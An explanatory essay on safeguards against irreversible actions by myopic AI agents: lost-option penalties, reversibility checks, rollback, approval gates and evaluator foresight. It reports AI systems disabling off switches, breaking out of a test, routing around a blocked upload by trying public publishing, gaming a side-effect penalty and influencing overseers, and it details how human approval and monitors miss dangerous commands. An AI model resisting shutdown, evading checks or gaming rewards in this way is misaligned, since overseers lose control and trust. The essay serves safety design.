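The risk may also be spread across too many cases for anyone to single out the dangerous ones. Jones and colleagues found that much of the risk often comes from the few worst requests, but that the total can be high even when no single request is very likely to cause a failure. In Christiano's scenario, where the harm comes from a thousand small steps, even a perfect detector of ruinous actions would flag nothing, because no single step is ruinous.

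## What must be added to myopia to guard against irreversible steps?

Developers can't yet test an agent thoroughly enough to rule out a ruinous step, so they need safeguards that stop such a step or limit its effects. Myopia makes those safeguards easier to rely on, because an agent whose objective ends with the episode has no reason to spend months gathering money and access, to hide its aims until it is released, or to disable backups today so that nobody can recover from an attack next month.

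Within an episode, though, a myopic agent can still get around a safeguard that blocks its reward, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke out of their test in July 2026. Myopia also doesn't prevent mistakes, harmful requests or ruinous steps that earn reward. An agent could still release self-copying code, set off a cascade, delete the last copy of something or disclose hazardous information. The table gives a rough judgment of how well five additions protect against each of these.

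| Addition | Self-copying code | Cascades | Deletion | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Penalty for lost options** | If the forecast includes the spread | Rarely | Yes | If the forecast includes who knows what |
| **Reversibility check** | If it covers publishing | Rarely | Yes | Yes, but it also blocks ordinary messages |
| **Rollback** | No | Repairs the systems only | Yes | No |
| **Approval, delay and staged release** | Approval and delay | Yes, mainly staged release | Yes | Approval and delay |
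| **Foresight from the evaluator** | Yes | Known dangers only | Yes | Yes |

### Penalties for lost options

Developers can subtract a penalty from an agent's reward when an action closes off possibilities. In the version that Krakovna and colleagues tested, the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the action, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline, such as the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Their measure of the difference $d$ is relative reachability:

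$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\left(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\right)$$

The sum is over all possible states $\mathcal{S}$, and $R$ is the reachability defined earlier. The result is how much harder the action has made it to reach a state, on average.

In an example room with two rows of three squares, an agent starts at the top left and its goal is the top right. A vase stands on the square between them and breaks if the agent steps there. The agent can stand on five squares while the vase is whole and on six once it is broken, so the room has 11 possible states. At the start, the agent can reach all of them. After breaking the vase, it can reach only the six with a broken vase, so with $\gamma_r = 1$ the penalty measure is 5/11, or about 0.45. If it walks around the vase instead, it can still reach all 11 states.

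Suppose that reaching the goal earns 50 and each step costs 1. The direct route takes two steps and earns 48, while the detour takes four and earns 46. With $\beta = 10$, the direct route is worth 43.5, so the agent takes the detour. It would do the same for any $\beta$ above 4.4.

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents by trial and error in similarly small worlds. In one, an agent without a penalty pushed a box into a corner, where it stayed stuck. With relative reachability, the agent took a slightly longer path and kept the box movable. But the researchers tried eight values of $\beta$ and kept the one that best matched the designers' true wishes, which would be harder to measure outside a toy world. They also acknowledge that calculating relative reachability exactly, which requires comparing all pairs of states, is impractical for anything more complex than these grids.

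Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured lost options differently. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalizes actions that change how well it could pursue them:

$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \, \frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the highest return the agent could still get for auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Suppose there are four auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing, and an action lowers one to 2. The fraction is 8/40, or 0.2. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the researchers' default, the agent loses 0.13 of reward. Raising one goal's value from 10 to 18 would reduce the reward by the same amount, because the formula counts gains in the agent's abilities as well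 as losses.

Turner and colleagues think of design as a series of corrections. If designers give a factory robot the wrong goal, they can fix the goal later, but the fix does little good if the robot has already broken the equipment. Broken equipment hinders almost any plan for the factory, so a robot that preserves its ability to pursue many goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one. In their grid world with a crate, five randomly generated goals were enough. But when the penalty weight $\lambda$ was above 1, the agent never reached its goal, because finishing would have ended the episode and every other option with it.

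Both methods depend on long forecasts. Results in the crate world were best when the auxiliary goals had a discount factor of about 0.996, which gives a reward 173 steps away half its full weight, although episodes lasted at most 20 steps. The agent can use these forecasts without caring about the future, because it only calculates how well it could pursue the auxiliary goals and gets no reward for pursuing them. If the developers apply the whole penalty at the step that causes the loss, an agent that maximizes only its next reward has a reason to avoid that step.

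Spreading the penalty over later steps creates bad incentives. In one experiment by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt that would have broken it. The penalty was measured against a world in which the agent had never acted and the vase had broken. The agent was penalized for every step on which the vase stayed whole, so some versions collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Comparing each action only with doing nothing at that moment removed this behavior, because the agent was penalized just once, when it earned the reward.

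But a single immediate comparison can miss delayed effects. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down in two steps unless it disables the off switch, and whose only auxiliary goal is to stay on. If it disables the switch now, the simple penalty from an immediate comparison is only 1, because an agent that does nothing now could still disable the switch at the next step. Comparing being on with being off would give a penalty of 250 (with a discount factor of 0.996). The agents that used the simple penalty disabled the switch. Both research teams therefore forecast what would follow if the agent did nothing more, which requires a good model of the world. The agents also needed several steps to earn their reward, so the experiments don't show how well such a penalty works with a one-step objective.

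Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the method to language-model agents, for which nobody can calculate exact values of $Q_i$. Several overseers, which can be small models or simple checks, score each proposed action and a cautious default such as doing nothing. The system adds up the differences between these scores to get a penalty $\Delta$, then picks the action with the highest $U - \lambda_t \Delta$, where $U$ is the agent's own score. After each action it updates the weight of the penalty:

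$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the loss that followed, between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is the average loss the developers will accept, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it takes 99 harmless actions to cancel one full loss. In tests on coding tasks and in games, the rate of violations came close to the chosen target. The guarantee applies to the average loss, so a target of 1% still permits 10,000 full losses in a million actions, and the system becomes stricter only after a loss. The method therefore suits low-stakes settings, where the first loss is tolerable.

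Penalties for lost options work best against deletion, since a missing database rules out many later states. Other irreversible actions are harder to cover. Publishing a worm or installing a faulty update is penalized only if the agent forecasts the spread or the hidden fault, and a leak is penalized only if the agent's world model includes who knows what. No penalty helps if the agent mistakes original files for copies, because it will forecast no loss.

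### Checking reversibility before an action

Developers can also leave the agent's reward alone and have a separate program check each action. In 2021 Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed learning reversibility from the order of events. If whole vases always come before broken ones in an agent's experience, breaking a vase is probably irreversible. This method needs no labeled examples, but the agent can learn only about kinds of loss that appear in its experience.

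*POLAR* relies on rules that people write in advance. For each tool that changes something, the rules state which other tool could reverse the change, under what conditions and at what loss. Before the agent uses a tool, the program looks for a sequence of actions that would undo the result and scores each step from 0 to 1. An exact reversal scores close to 1, and compensation with a modest loss, such as a cancellation fee, scored 0.81 or 0.855 in the tests. An irreversible step or an effect on outsiders scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the program refuses the agent's action if that score is below 0.80.

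The researchers tested this on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with six models and 150 attempted runs for each combination of model and business. The average task score improved in 8 of the 18 combinations. Four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on the airline tasks, where the smallest Llama model rose from 0.29 to 0.47. In the shop, the larger gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The program had blocked 150 of its attempts to return delivered goods, and customers may well have wanted those returns.

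It isn't clear that the reversibility rules produced the gains. One version of the program used only the rules for exact reversals. The airline had no such rules, so this version refused nearly every change there. In one model's runs on the airline tasks, it gained 0.087 and the full version gained 0.080, so a simple ban on changes might have done as well. The scores also measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, and nobody labeled the 1,745 blocked actions as harmful or harmless.

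Because the check happens outside the agent, it works the same way whatever the agent's horizon. It can stop deletions, as well as disclosures and the publication of code if its rules cover effects on outsiders, but such rules also stop ordinary emails. The rules are weakest against cascades, because a step that can start one, such as installing an update, usually looks reversible. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file, but millions of computers had already crashed. The program can also approve something it should refuse if a rule is missing.

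### Rollback and compensating actions

If a harmful action gets through, developers may still be able to reverse it. In 1987, database researchers described a way to do this for long transactions, called the saga. A saga is a series of steps, each paired with a compensating action. If a later step fails, the system carries out the compensating actions in reverse order. An agent that books a flight and a hotel and then finds that the traveler can't get a visa would cancel the hotel, then the flight, and pay any fees.

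*Revisable by Design* uses this idea for users who change their minds during a task. The system finds the earliest step that conflicts with the new instructions, undoes or compensates for the work from that point, and continues from there. In 1,008 test runs, this method matched the quality of starting over while discarding 14.6 times fewer completed steps. The tools were simulated and already labeled for reversibility, so the tests don't show whether compensation would work in practice.

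The paper also proves that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what the user now wants, no algorithm can avoid having to compensate for it. If the action is irreversible, no algorithm can fully satisfy the user. The proofs follow almost directly from the definitions, but they lead to the practical advice of adding undo functions to tools and putting irreversible steps last.

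Suppose a task has one irreversible step and nine others, each with a 5% chance of revealing that the whole task was a mistake. If the irreversible step comes first, the agent has a 37% chance of discovering the mistake too late ($1 - 0.95^9$). If it comes last, the agent can stop before taking it. A myopic agent has no particular reason to choose the safer order, but the software that runs it can hold irreversible actions in a queue until the other steps are finished.

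Few researchers have built systems of this kind. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information from one task to the next. Some form of rollback appeared in 27, or 6%, whereas 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. The 27 include systems that restore an agent's own memory, compensate for a half-finished task or undo effects on the outside world. The last group matters most here, and Ding and colleagues think it is rarer still. Their collection is selective and consists mostly of research papers, so it doesn't show how many companies keep good backups.

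They also point out that a system can trace the consequences of bad stored information only if it recorded, when the agent acted, which information led to the action. For example, an agent with an outdated price list might send 40 wrong quotations. Without such a record, the company could correct the list but would have to find those quotations itself.

Rollback protects well against deletion, provided the agent can't delete the saved copies. It can repair the computers after a cascade but can't make up for the canceled operations. It does almost nothing about a worm or a leak, since the worm's copies or the leaked data are on other people's machines.

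### Approval, delay and staged release

An approval gate makes the agent wait for a person's consent before it acts. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues recommended such gates for decisions too important to delegate, such as a large irreversible payment. They worried that people would become a "rubber stamp", since someone who has to approve many actions must decide quickly and may not understand what each one does.

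Later evidence supports this worry. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may suit ordinary programming, but a person watching is unlikely to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

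Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives more direct evidence. Users approve 97% of the requests they see. Most requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and swapped one request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. They refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

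Anthropic's automatic check stopped 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6%, so the testers added almost nothing. Anthropic, which sells the product, has since made the check the default for many customers. The testers were not working on code they cared about, so people may be more careful in their own projects. The check still missed one command in nine, whereas in the earlier calculation for a billion actions, a detector could miss at most one dangerous action in 800.

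Asking for approval less often would at least save time. If an agent takes 250 actions a day and each request takes ten seconds, approving them all takes 42 minutes. Approving only the 0.8% that appear irreversible takes 20 seconds. People would probably give each request more attention if there were fewer, but the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Reviewing a whole plan may work better than reviewing single commands. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, though many of those rejections may be about taste rather than safety.

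Approval gates can also give a myopic agent an incentive to avoid them. If its episode ends while a request is waiting, the agent gets no reward for asking, so training may favor a route that needs no permission. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public website, but an automatic check blocked it. Shavit and colleagues warn that an agent could also persuade someone else to take a forbidden action. Developers could remove part of this incentive by scoring a sensible request as highly as a finished task.

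An action can be undone while its final effect is delayed. A mail program that holds messages for ten minutes lets the sender cancel them, and a storage service can keep deleted files for a week. If people notice half of the remaining mistaken deletions each day, a seven-day delay would catch about 99% of them. Delays also protect against leaks and the mistaken release of code, but only if someone checks the material before it goes out.

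Staged release limits how many systems a mistake reaches at first. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty file to 1% of the more than 8 million computers that crashed, and waited, the other 99% would have kept running. This works for faults that appear quickly, but Microsoft's email defect stayed hidden for more than three months, far longer than most companies would wait between stages. Staging doesn't help much with a worm or a secret, because either can spread from a single copy.

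### Foresight from the evaluator

Gates and checks act on one step at a time, but an agent can also learn from its reward to avoid whole classes of steps. In MONA, the reward for each action includes an overseer's forecast of its effects. The agent can therefore learn to avoid later harm without a long horizon, but only if the overseer foresees that harm.

The forecast can be rough. In the earlier example, action B earned 0.1 more than action A but had a 1% chance of causing a loss of 10,000. If the overseer subtracts the expected loss from the reward for B, the agent avoids B whenever the overseer puts the chance above one in 100,000. An overseer who underestimated the risk by a factor of almost 1,000 would still keep the agent away from B. But if the overseer doesn't know that the loss is possible, the estimate is zero and the agent takes B every time. Harms that the overseer hasn't thought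 of are therefore a much greater danger than inaccurate estimates.

An overseer can easily learn that publishing self-copying code, wiping a backup or giving out instructions for a weapon is dangerous, and can penalize those steps in training. Cascading failures are harder to foresee. CrowdStrike's own checking program approved the faulty file, and Microsoft's engineers did not expect three ordinary conditions to combine. People can miss even obvious dangers when they aren't looking for them, as Anthropic's testers showed, though an overseer with more time and a specific list of dangers should do better.

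Overseers can learn from accidents, but they shouldn't adjust an action's score after seeing how that episode turned out. If they did, the agent could learn to influence what they see, as one did in MONA's loan experiment. It is safer to draw general lessons from an accident, such as a rule against deleting folders that contain links, and apply them to forecasts about new actions.

Training scores also don't stop an action as it happens. An agent that has learned to avoid one kind of deletion may not recognize an unfamiliar one, so even with foresight in training, the system still needs a gate or a backup.

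### Should the AI itself care about the long term?

All five additions put the caution outside the agent's goals. Developers could instead build an agent that cares about avoiding lasting harm. Such an agent would have a reason to wait for the test in the database example, or to check whether a folder holds the originals, even if no overseer had thought of the danger. It sees every action it takes, while a person sees only a few, and it doesn't get tired after 50 requests. These advantages will probably grow as agents work faster and on longer tasks.

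The strongest argument against this is that concern for the future also gives an agent reasons to resist people. An agent that wants to prevent a loss next year must still be running then, or at least make sure that its successors share its aims. It may also decide that people are about to cause the loss. Small versions of both problems appeared in the penalty experiments. In the sushi restaurant, agents penalized for losing options compared with the starting state took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it. In another simulated environment, Krakovna and colleagues found that some agents with a penalty for lost options disabled their off switch, because being switched off would have lost them options and the penalty counted only losses.

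Penalizing gains as well as losses stopped the agents from disabling the switch in that test. But this penalty can also discourage useful changes, and the result shows how much depends on the details of the objective. A far-sighted agent with a mistaken idea of harm could be worse than one with no concern for harm, because it would persistently act on the mistake. Developers would also find it hard to tell an agent that is careful for the right reasons from one that is only acting careful until its release.

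Developers can train an agent to be careful about its own next step without giving it long-term goals. Shavit and colleagues suggest default behaviors such as choosing the least disruptive way to do a task and asking when the user's wishes are unclear. According to The Decoder, Claude Code already stops to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it, and 11% of those stops are to get approval or confirmation. Developers can reward a question in the same episode the agent asks it, so the habit fits a myopic objective.

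This narrower caution has gaps too. An agent that avoids taking irreversible steps itself won't prevent others from taking them, and doing nothing isn't always safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash. Compared with a crash, almost anything the agent does looks harmless, including spilling coffee in the car. Someone still has to choose a safe default for each kind of work, and a driver, a nurse's assistant and a program that manages a power grid would need different ones.
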